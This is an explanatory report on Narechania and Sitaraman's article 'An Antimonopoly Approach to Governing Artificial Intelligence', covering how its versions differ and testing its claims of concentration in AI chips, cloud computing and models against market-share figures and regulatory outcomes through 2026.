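# Narechania and Sitaraman's "An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence": its diagnosis of the AI stack

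## The paper, its two versions and its use in policy debate

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a law review article by Tejas Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. They argue that a few large companies control the chips, data centers and models that AI products depend on, even though the market for those products looks lively, with new ones appearing almost every day. If governments leave this oligopoly (a market dominated by a few firms) alone, they expect it to raise prices, shut out rivals, make supply chains fragile, widen inequality and give a few companies too much political influence. They want lawmakers to shape the market early instead of waiting for abuses and suing over them.

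Most legal writing on AI at the time dealt with the effects of AI products, such as biased decisions, misinformation, lost jobs and liability for accidents. Market structure got much less attention, though Narechania and Sitaraman point to work on it by staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies, and by two advocacy organizations, the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute. They believe theirs is the first account in legal scholarship of the market structure of the whole AI supply chain, from chips to consumer products.

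### What each author brought

Narechania had already argued, in "Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly" (Iowa Law Review, 2022), that AI markets might concentrate because machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive, while answering one more question with it is cheap, so a second firm that trains a similar model repeats the largest expense. There is also a data-network effect, in which users' data improve the product and the better product attracts more users. Narechania also suggested there that some familiar faults of AI systems are partly problems of market power, since a firm without rivals has less reason to fix them, an idea that reappears in the joint paper.

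Sitaraman's earlier work was mostly about remedies. With Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, Sitaraman wrote a casebook, *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022), on the law that governs industries such as railroads, telephones and electricity. The joint paper calls this body of law "NPU law." *The Public Option* (2019), written with Anne Alstott, is about goods and services that governments provide alongside private ones, such as the US Postal Service's parcel delivery. Sitaraman also co-wrote a 2019 New York Times opinion piece proposing a public option for AI. The joint paper describes such proposals as appearing in "popular writings and without much analysis."

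### The stack and its vocabulary

Narechania and Sitaraman describe the AI supply chain as a "technology stack," in which each layer depends on those below it. They took this picture from the industry and reprint a diagram by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The bottom layer is hardware, chiefly the chips that carry out the calculations. Above it is cloud computing, meaning warehouses of servers that customers rent over the internet. The model layer consists of training data, the models and the means of accessing them. The top layer is applications, the products that people use.

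A single request to ChatGPT uses all four layers of the AI stack. When one of the authors asked ChatGPT for a joke about AI, the application passed the request to a model, GPT-4. The model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Azure needs chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. The request therefore depended on at least four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

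GPT-4 is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses. Outside developers can reach it only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. With open-weight models, by contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. The authors usually call these models "open source," though they note that openness comes in degrees.

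Barriers to entry, such as the price of building data centers, protect established firms from newcomers at every layer. Many of these firms are also vertically integrated, meaning that they operate in two or more layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out cloud computing, trains models and offers applications. Because the layers depend on one another, an integrated firm can favor its own products over those of rivals who rely on its service, a practice known as self-preferencing. It might charge rival developers more for access to a model than it charges its own application business, or give that business early access to a better version.

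### Remedies and limits

Narechania and Sitaraman use "antimonopoly tools" to mean all policies against the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopoly and oligopoly. Antitrust law is one of these tools, but it works mostly ex post, through enforcement after harm occurs. The authors put more weight on ex ante rules, which governments set beforehand.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose four kinds of remedy. Industrial policy means public investment in domestic production, such as the US subsidies for chip factories, which they would steer toward newer and smaller firms where possible. NPU law would apply rules from older utilities, such as a ban on cloud providers competing in the layers above, a duty to treat all customers alike, or a requirement that rival systems work together. Public options would include a government-run cloud. Cooperatives, which their users own and control, could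 run a cloud service or govern a model.

The authors do not try to cover every problem with AI or to rank the problems by importance. They also do not say how best to adopt the tools. Courts could develop some of them through the common law, agencies could write others into regulations under existing statutes, and Congress could enact any of them. The paper does not include a draft bill or an estimate of what the remedies would cost.

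### From working paper to journal article

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* exists in two versions, which differ enough that it matters which one a reader uses. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research program that Sitaraman directs, released the first as a working paper in October 2023. It is a 50-page draft in which some footnotes still point to "note xx." The Yale Law & Policy Review published the revised article in volume 43, starting at page 95. The volume is dated 2024, and one footnote cites a ChatGPT reply from November 5 of that year, so the revision took about a year.

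The most noticeable change in the article is how it arranges the economic harms. In the working paper, Narechania and Sitaraman went through them layer by layer (hardware, cloud, models and applications). This made it easy to see which companies might do what, but it was repetitive, because copying a customer's product came up under cloud, models and applications. In the article, they sort the same material by type of abuse: price and quality, self-preferencing and discrimination, copying, anticompetitive acquisitions, and lock-in (making it hard for customers to leave). These categories are closer to the ones competition lawyers use.

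The working paper discussed the cost of data and the data-network effect among the harms of concentration in models. In the article, Narechania and Sitaraman moved this discussion to their description of the model layer, where they present both as reasons to expect concentration. The discussion fits better there, because an advantage from users' data is a cause of market power, whether or not that power harms anyone.

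The article also adds a section on open-source AI, a subject the working paper covered in one skeptical paragraph. The section's title describes open-source AI's promise of competition as "false." This addition brings the number of general lessons from four to five. The original four are that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate now, that ex ante rules will probably work better than lawsuits, that regulation can help innovation, and that attention to market structure can also reduce problems such as bias. Much of the argument depends on the first. The authors warn that if regulators wait until they fully understand a technology, its makers may by then be powerful enough to block the rules, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). This warning supports early action only if the market's structure will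 last.

#### The missing section on licensing

The largest cut is a section on entry restrictions and licensing. Such rules let firms into a market only if they register with a regulator or obtain its approval. In the working paper, Narechania and Sitaraman gave three justifications for them:

- **Safety and reliability.** Governments license airline pilots and nuclear power plants for this reason.
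- **Wasteful competition.** American railroads spent heavily on competing tracks, then cut prices until many of them went bankrupt or merged, leaving abandoned lines behind.
- **Universal service.** Energy companies would rather serve cities, which are cheap to reach, than the countryside. A regulator can limit entry, oblige the remaining firms to serve everyone and average the costs across customers.

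Entry restrictions for AI could take several forms. Regulators might approve certain foundation models, and the applications built on them, only after checking that they work and pose no substantial risk of bias or of harm to health and safety. Narechania and Sitaraman compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medical systems that include AI. Cloud providers might have to "know their customers," as banks do. Applications might have to register with the model or cloud they use, so that someone could trace dangerous behavior afterward. Entry restrictions might also prevent wasteful duplication among model developers.

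The authors do not explain why they removed the section. It fit awkwardly with the rest of the paper, because a license is itself a barrier to entry and large companies can bear the cost of obtaining one more easily than small companies can. In a footnote in both versions, the authors acknowledge that obligations of this kind might make entry harder. The footnote accompanies a brief suggestion that governments could require licenses for users of cloud services or models. That suggestion remains in the revised version as an example in the section on another remedy.

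#### Softer wording, same prediction

Elsewhere, Narechania and Sitaraman kept their claims but softened the wording. They changed "an AI oligopoly" to "an unregulated AI oligopoly," which shifts the objection from the existence of a few dominant firms to the lack of rules for them. In describing the industry's concentration, they replaced "suffers from" with "evinces."

The treatment of antitrust changed in a similar way. The working paper called ex ante rules "superior tools" to case-by-case enforcement. The article calls them "important complements" to it, and Narechania and Sitaraman add that they do not want to abandon antitrust. Both texts give the same reasons for thinking antitrust insufficient. Cases take years and deal with one company at a time. The US Supreme Court has also made several kinds of claim hard to win. For example, a company that accuses a rival of selling below cost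 to drive it out must also show that the rival could probably recover its losses later. A dominant supplier that has no duty to sell to its competitors also has no duty to offer them a price at which they can compete.

The article drops the working paper's warnings that AI could squeeze out middle-class jobs and make fake images and videos cheaper to spread. Either could happen in a market with a hundred competing AI companies, so the case about concentration is tighter without them.

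Narechania and Sitaraman did not soften their prediction. Both conclusions state that one firm or a handful already dominates parts of the industry, and that a few companies will probably come to dominate all four layers together. They also did little to update the numbers. The market-share estimates for Nvidia, TSMC and the big cloud providers are the same in both versions and rest on sources from 2023 or earlier, so anyone who cites the article for the state of the market in 2024 is using figures that are a year or more out of date.

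### The brief, the poll and the Senate

The working paper came out as part of a campaign. Alongside it, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator released a short version for policymakers, Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. *Antimonopoly Tools* presents the same four layers and the main harms, argues for utility-style rules and a public option for cloud computing, and includes the licensing proposals. In a companion paper, Sitaraman and Ramsay Eyre, an analyst at the Accelerator, proposed a "U.S. AI Service" of government experts who would advise regulators and help agencies buy and use AI.

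There was also a poll. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,006 people between September 8 and 11, 2023, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The headline result, in the Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023), a press release on the site of an American advocacy organization, is that 75% think Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta should not have so much power and that someone should prevent them from controlling the AI industry. Majorities also backed specific remedies:

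| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Break up the big AI companies | 68% |
| Regulate the big cloud providers as public utilities | 76% |
| Create a public cloud to compete with private ones | 73% |
| Build a government cloud for AI scientists and researchers | 81% |

These numbers deserve some caution, partly because the release paraphrases the 75% question instead of quoting it. The paraphrase combines an opinion about power in general with one about AI, and a person could hold the first without the second. The description of the breakup proposal includes its goal of keeping the companies from controlling the whole sector, and people tend to like a policy more when they hear what it is good for. The program that sponsored the poll was also promoting the remedies. The poll is decent evidence that Americans in 2023 were receptive to the idea, but weaker evidence that three-quarters of them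 had a settled view on the structure of the AI industry.

In November 2023, Sitaraman took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. He submitted a written statement, *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (Sitaraman, 2023), which he acknowledges draws heavily on the policy brief. The statement compares the lower layers of the stack, "especially cloud and models," to electricity, and recommends that Congress regulate them with the tools it has used for other utilities.

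The statement differs from the paper, however. Its list of solutions omits cooperatives and industrial policy but includes the proposal for a corps of government AI experts. It also includes licensing, and Sitaraman suggested that entry restrictions could also keep foreign owners out of parts of the AI stack. Senators therefore received a version of the argument in which licensing was one of the main tools, about a year before Narechania and Sitaraman published a version without it. The statement shows that the diagnosis was presented to the Senate, but not that any senator acted on it.

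## Chips and cloud computing: where the paper finds the most concentration

Narechania and Sitaraman find the fewest suppliers in the two lowest layers of the stack, chips and cloud computing. A company that dominates either one has some power over every layer above it.

### The chip supply chain

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images. Drawing an image and training a model both take many small calculations at the same time, which is why GPUs became the usual chips for AI. An alternative is the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which can do a narrow set of tasks faster but adapts less well when the software changes.

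The supply chain for AI chips runs through three dominant companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits, and it charges up to $200 million for each. TSMC uses these machines to make chips that other companies design, and it had 58.5% of this "foundry" market in 2022. Samsung was second with 15.8%, and no other company could make similarly small and powerful chips. Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes, had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI GPUs, according to press reports from 2023. A new rival to Nvidia would still have to hire TSMC or Samsung, and both buy their most advanced machines from ASML.

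Older chips are a poor substitute for new ones. Citing a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, Narechania and Sitaraman explain that older chips have larger, slower transistors that use more electricity. Only the richest companies could afford the electricity to run them at the scale AI requires. AI developers therefore compete for the newest chips, which come from the fewest suppliers.

The authors illustrate the expense with an estimate from a February 2023 CNBC article. To offer ChatGPT to every user of its search engine, Bing, Microsoft might have needed more than 20,000 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. One such server cost about $200,000. The authors do not multiply the two numbers, but the result is $4 billion:

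20,000 servers × $200,000 = $4,000,000,000

At $10,000 each, the 160,000 chips account for $1.6 billion of the $4 billion, and the rest pays for the systems around them. The paper cites an estimate of $80 billion for Google, which answers many more searches. These sums cover only equipment, and they are guesses about a service Microsoft had just launched, running on a chip Nvidia had already replaced with the H100. The H100 cost about $40,000 and was roughly three times as powerful. The $4 billion indicates how much money a company needed to compete in 2023, but not what the same service would cost today.

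### Three barriers in cloud computing

Most AI companies rent servers instead of buying them. Narechania and Sitaraman give three reasons why a few companies supply most of these servers.

Capital cost is the most obvious barrier to entry. A cloud provider has to build data centers, fill them with servers and connect them before it can earn much. Narechania and Sitaraman quote a congressional staff report that describes this as "bigger than building a cellular network" and feasible only for countries and major companies.

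Switching costs protect a provider even against rivals that already have data centers. Each cloud works a little differently, so a customer who moves may have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new system and risk interrupting its service. Some businesses have said that a 20% discount would not be enough to make them switch. Providers also charge customers "egress fees" for taking data out of the cloud. A company with a large archive on Amazon's servers, for example, might find cheaper processors at Google but have to pay Amazon to move the archive there.

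The remaining barrier is a network effect. A cloud with many users attracts developers, who write software for it, and the software attracts more users. Developers also become skilled in the system they use most, which gives their next employer a reason to choose that system.

Narechania and Sitaraman describe the cloud market as an oligopoly of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They report Amazon's share as 30% to almost 40%, depending on the year and the analyst, and Microsoft's as about 20%, with Google further behind. They note that people have compared computing to a utility since at least 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that it might one day resemble the telephone system.

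### Should the same companies own both?

Chips and cloud computing were already becoming more integrated when the paper appeared. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were designing their own AI chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia, and Nvidia had launched its own cloud service in March 2023. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore compare three ways the industry could develop.

Under monopoly, one company supplies nearly all GPUs, which is how Narechania and Sitaraman describe the market up to the time of writing. Under separated competition, several companies make GPUs, and none of them owns or invests in a cloud provider or any other business higher in the stack. Under vertical integration, several companies make GPUs and also run clouds. Narechania and Sitaraman saw tentative signs of a move from monopoly to vertical integration.

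Narechania and Sitaraman are comfortable only with competition among chipmakers that are separate from cloud providers. A monopolist could raise prices, favor some buyers over others or obstruct new rivals. If cloud providers made their own chips, Nvidia would have competitors, but each provider would have a reason to keep its best chips for its own cloud. A newcomer might then have to build chips and data centers at once, which is much harder than building either alone.

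Narechania and Sitaraman argue in a footnote that AI may be an exception to some economists' theory that a monopolist gains nothing by expanding into a neighboring market. Under that theory, if only one company sells GPUs, it can already take all the available profit through their price, so it has no need to dominate the cloud as well. But there are exceptions. For instance, a company that controls access to a platform can hold up products that depend on it to extract more money.

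Even so, Narechania and Sitaraman do not conclude that regulators should keep chips and cloud separate. Chips have to work closely with the machines around them, and a company that makes both can design them to fit each other. An ASIC works best when its designers know which model it will run. Nvidia also says that running supercomputers helps it recruit, since talented engineers want to work on more than chip design. Narechania and Sitaraman compare the question to an older American dispute about whether cable companies should have to open their networks to rival internet providers. The cable companies argued that they needed control of the wires to provide good service, but they also stood to profit from that control, which made it hard to tell how much of the technical argument was true. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman would give the decision to an expert regulator with the power to demand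 technical information.

That answer is reasonable, but it makes the diagnosis harder to test. If Google's chips take business from Nvidia, that weakens the complaint about monopoly but strengthens the one about integration.

Narechania and Sitaraman also expected integration to go further in inference, where a finished model answers users' questions, than in training. Training takes so much processing power that even the largest companies might keep buying Nvidia's GPUs for it. Google was already an exception, since in 2022 it had trained its PaLM model on its own chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

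### How concentrated is "concentrated"?

The abstract of Narechania and Sitaraman's working paper described parts of the supply chain as "already monopolistic or oligopolistic." The article's abstract calls them "highly concentrated," a milder-sounding term that has a technical meaning in US competition policy. Narechania and Sitaraman do not check whether their figures meet that definition.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five companies of equal size score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones, so ten companies with 3% each add only 90 points together.

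The two US competition agencies' December 2023 merger guidelines define a highly concentrated market as one above 1,800 points. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced in February 2025 that they remained in effect. The agencies use the threshold to decide which mergers deserve suspicion, but exceeding it is not in itself illegal.

The table applies the index to the paper's figures, using a 10% share for Google because the paper's text does not give one. It counts only the companies listed, so the true values are slightly higher.

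| Market | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the smallest chips | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia 80% to 95% | 6,400 to 9,025 |
| Foundries | TSMC 58.5%, Samsung 15.8% | 3,672 |
| Cloud, low estimate | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 10% | 1,400 |
| Cloud, high estimate | Amazon 40%, Microsoft 20%, Google 10% | 2,100 |

Chips pass the test easily, but whether cloud computing passes depends on which estimate of Amazon's share one uses. The guidelines in force when the working paper came out, in October 2023, set the threshold at 2,500, and cloud computing falls short of that even on the high estimate.

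Much of the disagreement about cloud comes from how analysts define the market. Some count only rented computing power and storage. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, also includes platforms for developers and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer, as TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3* explains. For the third quarter of 2021, ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* reported Synergy's shares for the three companies as 33%, 20% and 10%, which gives an index of 1,589. In the narrower market for public cloud, the same companies had 70%. If they divided it in the same proportions, the index would be about 1,960, which would make that market highly concentrated, while the broader one probably is not.

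How one defines the market matters for chips too, though chips are concentrated under any of these definitions. ASML has a monopoly only on the most advanced lithography machines, since Nikon and Canon sell machines for simpler chips. TSMC's 58.5% share covers all contract chip manufacturing, including chips for cars and household appliances, so it probably understates TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing. Nvidia's share depends on whether one counts the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centers. Customers could not buy Google's TPUs in 2023, but they could rent them through Google's cloud, so TPUs competed indirectly with Nvidia's chips.

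A low score would not prove that cloud customers are well off either. The index measures only how companies divide a market, so it would be the same whether every customer could switch providers overnight or none could switch at all. The paper's evidence on switching costs therefore matters more here than the market shares do. "Oligopoly" describes cloud computing well on any of these estimates, but "highly concentrated" is accurate on only some of them.

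The age of the figures is a bigger weakness. The claim that only Samsung can match TSMC's smallest chips comes from 2020, and the cloud shares mostly describe 2021. The chart accompanying the cloud shares is from Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, and investors who fund start-ups might want lower cloud bills. But Synergy's independent estimates are close to the paper's, so the choice of source did not distort the shares much.

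### Chips in 2026

Nvidia still leads, but by a smaller margin. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, a short trade-news item from January 2026, puts its share of the world's AI computing power at more than 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest. That leaves little for AMD, the other large American seller of GPUs, or for Huawei in China. At 60%, Nvidia alone would add 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

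The 95% and 60% figures measure different things, so the difference between them should not be read as a decline. The older figures are shares of GPU sales, which exclude Google's and Amazon's own chips. The newer one includes those chips and measures computing power instead of sales. The research organization Epoch AI makes estimates of this kind in its database *AI Chip Sales*. It estimates how many chips of each type a company has delivered, then converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing their rated calculations per second, though real performance can differ. Its uncertainty ranges typically span a factor of about two, and it has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon.

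At the end of 2025, Google nonetheless held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Epoch AI attributes this lead to Google's TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes Google's chip program as the most mature among the large cloud companies. Epoch AI also expected Google to start selling TPUs to outside customers, such as the AI developer Anthropic, during 2026. Google would then compete directly with Nvidia instead of being a customer with an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

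Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The paper's tentative prediction has therefore held up well. Competition in chip design has increased, and much of it comes from companies that also own the largest clouds. These designers still rely mainly on TSMC for manufacturing, so they have added little competition there.

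### Cloud computing in 2026

Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy's estimate that companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The three largest providers are the same as in the paper, but the gaps between them have narrowed.

| | Q3 2021 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
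| Google | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Index, these three only | 1,589 | 1,410 | 1,293 |

Including the smaller companies that Synergy lists brings the 2026 index to about 1,360, well below 1,800. Yet the three leaders' combined share has barely changed since 2021, when it was 63%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) also reports 63% for 2025, and the share fell to 61% in 2026. The index fell mainly because Amazon's lead over Google shrank from 23 percentage points to 10.

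This fits poorly with the argument about network effects. If users and developers always drew more of each other to the largest cloud, Amazon's lead should have grown. Fast growth in the market may partly explain why it didn't. The market doubled in two years, so about half of current spending is new. A customer adding a large AI project may risk less by choosing a different provider than one moving an existing business.

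Newcomers have also gained small shares of the market. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026, it had 2% of the market. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had acquired the AI company xAI, had 3%, and Anthropic had 2%. Anthropic mainly develops models and buys computing power from others, so its inclusion is another sign of how broadly Synergy defines the market.

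These companies show that the capital barrier can be overcome, though all of them needed exceptional amounts of money to do it. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that some consolidation will follow. The paper's prediction would look much worse if the newcomers were still independent and growing in five years.

### The British cloud investigation

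The United Kingdom conducted the most thorough official test of the paper's argument about cloud computing. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began studying the market in October 2022. A year later, it reported "clear indications" that the market was not working well, a finding that Narechania and Sitaraman cite. It also referred the matter to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which issued its final decision on July 31, 2025, according to the timetable of its *Cloud services market investigation*.

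According to BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe* (2025), the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of UK customers' cloud spending. Even at 30% each, the two alone would bring the index to 1,800, so the UK cloud market is more concentrated than the global one. The CMA also found that customers faced barriers to switching and a risk of technical lock-in, much as "An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence" had described.

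The CMA also argued that Microsoft, which sells widely used software as well as cloud services, has licensing terms that push customers who need Windows Server toward Azure. The paper's account of cloud barriers does not include this complaint. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reports that both Microsoft and AWS objected to the CMA's findings.

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status," which would allow it to write binding rules for them. On March 31, 2026, the CMA's board declined for now to investigate whether the companies should have that status. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), an article by the British law firm Macfarlanes, calls the decision a surprise. The board accepted promises from both companies on egress fees and on making their systems work better with others. These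 promises are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026). The board also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, but not its cloud.

Another law firm, Steptoe, defended the outcome in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* (2026), pointing out that cloud computing has no monopoly supplier and that other large companies compete in it. That is true, but Narechania and Sitaraman's argument concerns an oligopoly, and the CMA's own investigators had found harm to competition in a market with two leaders. The British case supports their account of the barriers more than it supports any hope of quick regulation. Three and a half years after Ofcom started, customers had only voluntary promises, and if Amazon or Microsoft broke them, the CMA would probably have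 to begin with the investigation it had just put off.

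## Models and applications: why the paper expects few winners

A company that has chips, or can rent them from a cloud provider, still needs a model. Narechania and Sitaraman expect a few large companies to dominate models as well. They have less evidence for this than for chips and cloud computing. They give no market shares for models, so they argue from barriers to entry and a forecast.

### Data, models and access

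The barriers begin with data, the first of the model layer's three sublayers.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion "tokens," or fragments of text, from web pages, Reddit posts, books and Wikipedia. The result is a statistical record of which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Jill" after "Jack and."

Much of this text was free to download, but other data is private. Google paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit, partly to get health data, and made a deal with the hospital group Ascension for patient records. Owners of free sources have also begun to restrict their use. Reddit asked AI developers for payment in 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright that December. Later developers may have to pay for text that early ones could collect before its owners objected. Even free data usually needs cleaning, checking and labeling.

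Training is the other large expense. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Meta used $25 million worth of Nvidia's A100 chips (2,500 chips at $10,000 each) and $100,000 of electricity to train its LLaMA-65B model. The $25 million is only a rough guide to the cost of a model, because it includes the full price of chips that Meta could reuse and leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

The developer then decides who may use the model. It can offer access through an API, which keeps the model on its own servers and lets it change the price or turn customers away. It can also put the model on a hub, such as the website Hugging Face, where other companies can download it and run it themselves. Some firms, like Google, work in all three sublayers, while others only sell data services or run a hub.

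Given these costs, Narechania and Sitaraman expect only one or a few foundation models for each type of use, such as text or images, in at least some fields. They add that a small number might even be efficient, because training several similar models wastes electricity.

### Why size might feed on itself

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, explain the economics more fully. Suppose training a model costs F and each answer costs c. A company that provides q answers then has an average cost of:

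average cost = F/q + c

If training costs $100 million, a company that provides a billion answers must recover 10 cents of training cost on each. With 100 billion answers, it needs only a tenth of a cent. A smaller rival with an equally expensive model therefore has to charge more or lose money.

Vipra and Korinek also point out that one model can do many jobs, from planning holidays to checking code, and that few engineers know how to build the best models. They conclude that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, but they expect "quite intense" competition among less capable ones. Narechania and Sitaraman do not develop this distinction.

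Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply directly to Narechania and Sitaraman in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that a high training cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. A market that large can support several companies. They acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, but attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. Research costs the same however many customers a company has, so leaving it out of the comparison understates the fixed cost.

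Narechania's data-network effect is a separate argument with four steps:

1. A company releases the first good product of its kind and attracts users.
2. The users' questions and reactions give it recent, relevant data that no rival has.
3. The company trains its model on this data, and the answers improve.
4. Better answers attract more users, who provide more data.

The argument depends on the third step, which requires that the product keep learning from its users and that additional data keep making it better. If a developer trains a model on web text and then sells it unchanged for a year, new users bring in revenue but don't give the developer a technical lead. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania concluded only that some applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where fixed costs are high and network effects strong. The joint paper likewise limits the effect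 to "some models."

Vipra and Korinek considered network effects minor compared with the savings from size. Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant." They explain that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math problem, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. A company can create good problems and good ways of checking the answers without any users.

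Narechania and Sitaraman list reinforcement learning among the methods that strengthen the data-network effect. Whether it does depends partly on what the term covers. A popular product provides more training data if the model learns from users' reactions, but not if it learns from a program that checks mathematics. Learning from users may become more important. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that developers of closed models could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. The data-network effect was probably weak when reasoning models became widespread, but it could still grow.

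### Many applications, few suppliers

Applications look like the exception to this concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman sort them by where their models come from:

| Kind of application | Example | What its maker depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated with its own model | ChatGPT | Chips and cloud computing |
| Built on another company's closed model | Patent-drafting tools that use GPT | The model owner's prices and terms, as well as chips and cloud computing |
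| Built on an open-weight model | Customer service chatbots that use LLaMA | Chips and cloud computing, and the model's license |

Starting an application is relatively cheap because another company has already paid to train the model, and a single answer costs little. But millions of answers cost a lot, and a successful application soon needs a large supply of computing power. The makers of patent-drafting tools built on GPT also risk OpenAI launching a competing tool, and OpenAI sets the terms on which it can use data from their tools in the next version of GPT.

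The number of applications is a poor measure of competition in the layers below, because a hundred competing chatbots could all use GPT and so share a supplier.

### Four doubts about open models

Narechania and Sitaraman give four reasons why open-weight models will not completely free developers from depending on a single supplier.

Some open models are more open than others. The license for Meta's Llama 3.1 requires Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users. This restriction affects giant competitors more than start-ups, but it shows that Meta kept some control. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Developers can run and adapt these models but would struggle to recreate them.

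The second reason is that a free model doesn't increase the number of chipmakers or cloud providers. The third is that companies using open models therefore still depend on those suppliers, who may offer competing products. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a cloud database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database, competing with the developers whose work it had used. Narechania and Sitaraman also mention Linux, the open-source operating system that never seriously challenged Windows. That example is weaker because Linux, though it failed on desktop computers, runs most of the servers in the cloud.

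Dominant companies can use openness to strengthen their position. Google made its Android phone software open source, which attracted developers and helped it compete with Apple, yet Android and Apple's iOS are still the only viable choices for most phones. Meta released PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, and researchers adopted it widely. Their work is now compatible with Meta's systems, so Meta can use it more easily.

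This last reason still looks strong in 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, can afford to give away a model if customers then rent its servers to run it.

Narechania and Sitaraman also warned that open models "may quickly fall behind" closed ones, but that hasn't happened. The gap was wide in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 had a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* By December 2024, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a similar comparison.

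Raschka measures the gap in time. For each open-weight model, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Release | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
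| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind by December 3, 2026. The true lag may be larger, because laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be closer to what customers would see on new tasks. Even ten months is a short lead for a company that hopes to charge monopoly prices.

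### Who controls the leading models?

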